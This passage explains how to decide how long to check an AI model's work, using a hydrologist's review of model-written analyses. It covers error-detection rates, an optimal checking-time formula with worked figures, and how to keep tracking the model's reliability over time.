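The least reliable figure in the calculation is probably d, her chance of noticing a wrong answer. She checked only five of the model's answers before she saw the outcomes. If one was wrong and she caught it, the Wilson interval for d runs from 21% to 100%. A colleague could improve the estimate by planting errors in finished analyses and counting how many she finds, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

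OpenAI's paper *GDPval* (2025) uses a similar calculation for people who try a model, review the result and redo the work if it is poor. Lijo notes that OpenAI's announcement described models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, while the paper reports a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 once reviewing and redoing are included. The paper's formula does not account for errors that the reviewer misses.

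Lijo also works out how long to check. He assumes that the chance of still not having found an error shrinks steadily with time, as in a search of open sea. If κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, and R is the time to redo the job, the best checking time is

V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Suppose the hydrologist loses 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, for each error she misses. If 30 minutes of checking finds 90% of errors, κ is about 13 minutes and q† is about 0.6%. She should check for about 49 minutes if the model is wrong 25% of the time, and for 28 minutes if it is wrong 5% of the time. Errors remain in 0.6% of jobs in both cases, so the better model saves her time without making her reports more accurate. Checking stops being worthwhile only if the model's error rate falls below 0.6%, and she would need about 510 jobs without an error to establish that.

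If she trusted the model too much, believing its error rate was 2.5% when it was really 25%, she would check for only 19 minutes. She would save about 39 minutes of her own time per job but lose 87 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. When she is unsure of the error rate, she should plan her checking around the higher end of the plausible range.

Lijo tested part of this with a language model as the reviewer of short financial briefs. When he told it that the drafts had a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. Human reviewers may behave differently. The formula also assumes that more checking always helps, which is false when the reviewer would not recognise the error, as with a town clerk who cannot tell that a formula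 is wrong.

### Next year's jobs

All these intervals apply only to jobs like the 20 she tested, done by the same model. If half of next year's jobs are in fractured rock, the model's overall success rate could change a lot, and the four such jobs in her test are too few to predict by how much. A new version of the model or new rules from a regulator could also move the rate in either direction.

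Because the hydrologist checks every analysis anyway, she can keep recording results after the test ends, noting whether each analysis was acceptable, what kind of job it was and which version of the model did it. If 60 of the first 80 are acceptable, the interval narrows to between 65% and 83%. These results are slightly less reliable than the test's, because she will count an analysis as acceptable if she misses an error in it. She should correct the record whenever a second well or a dry summer shows that an analysis was wrong.
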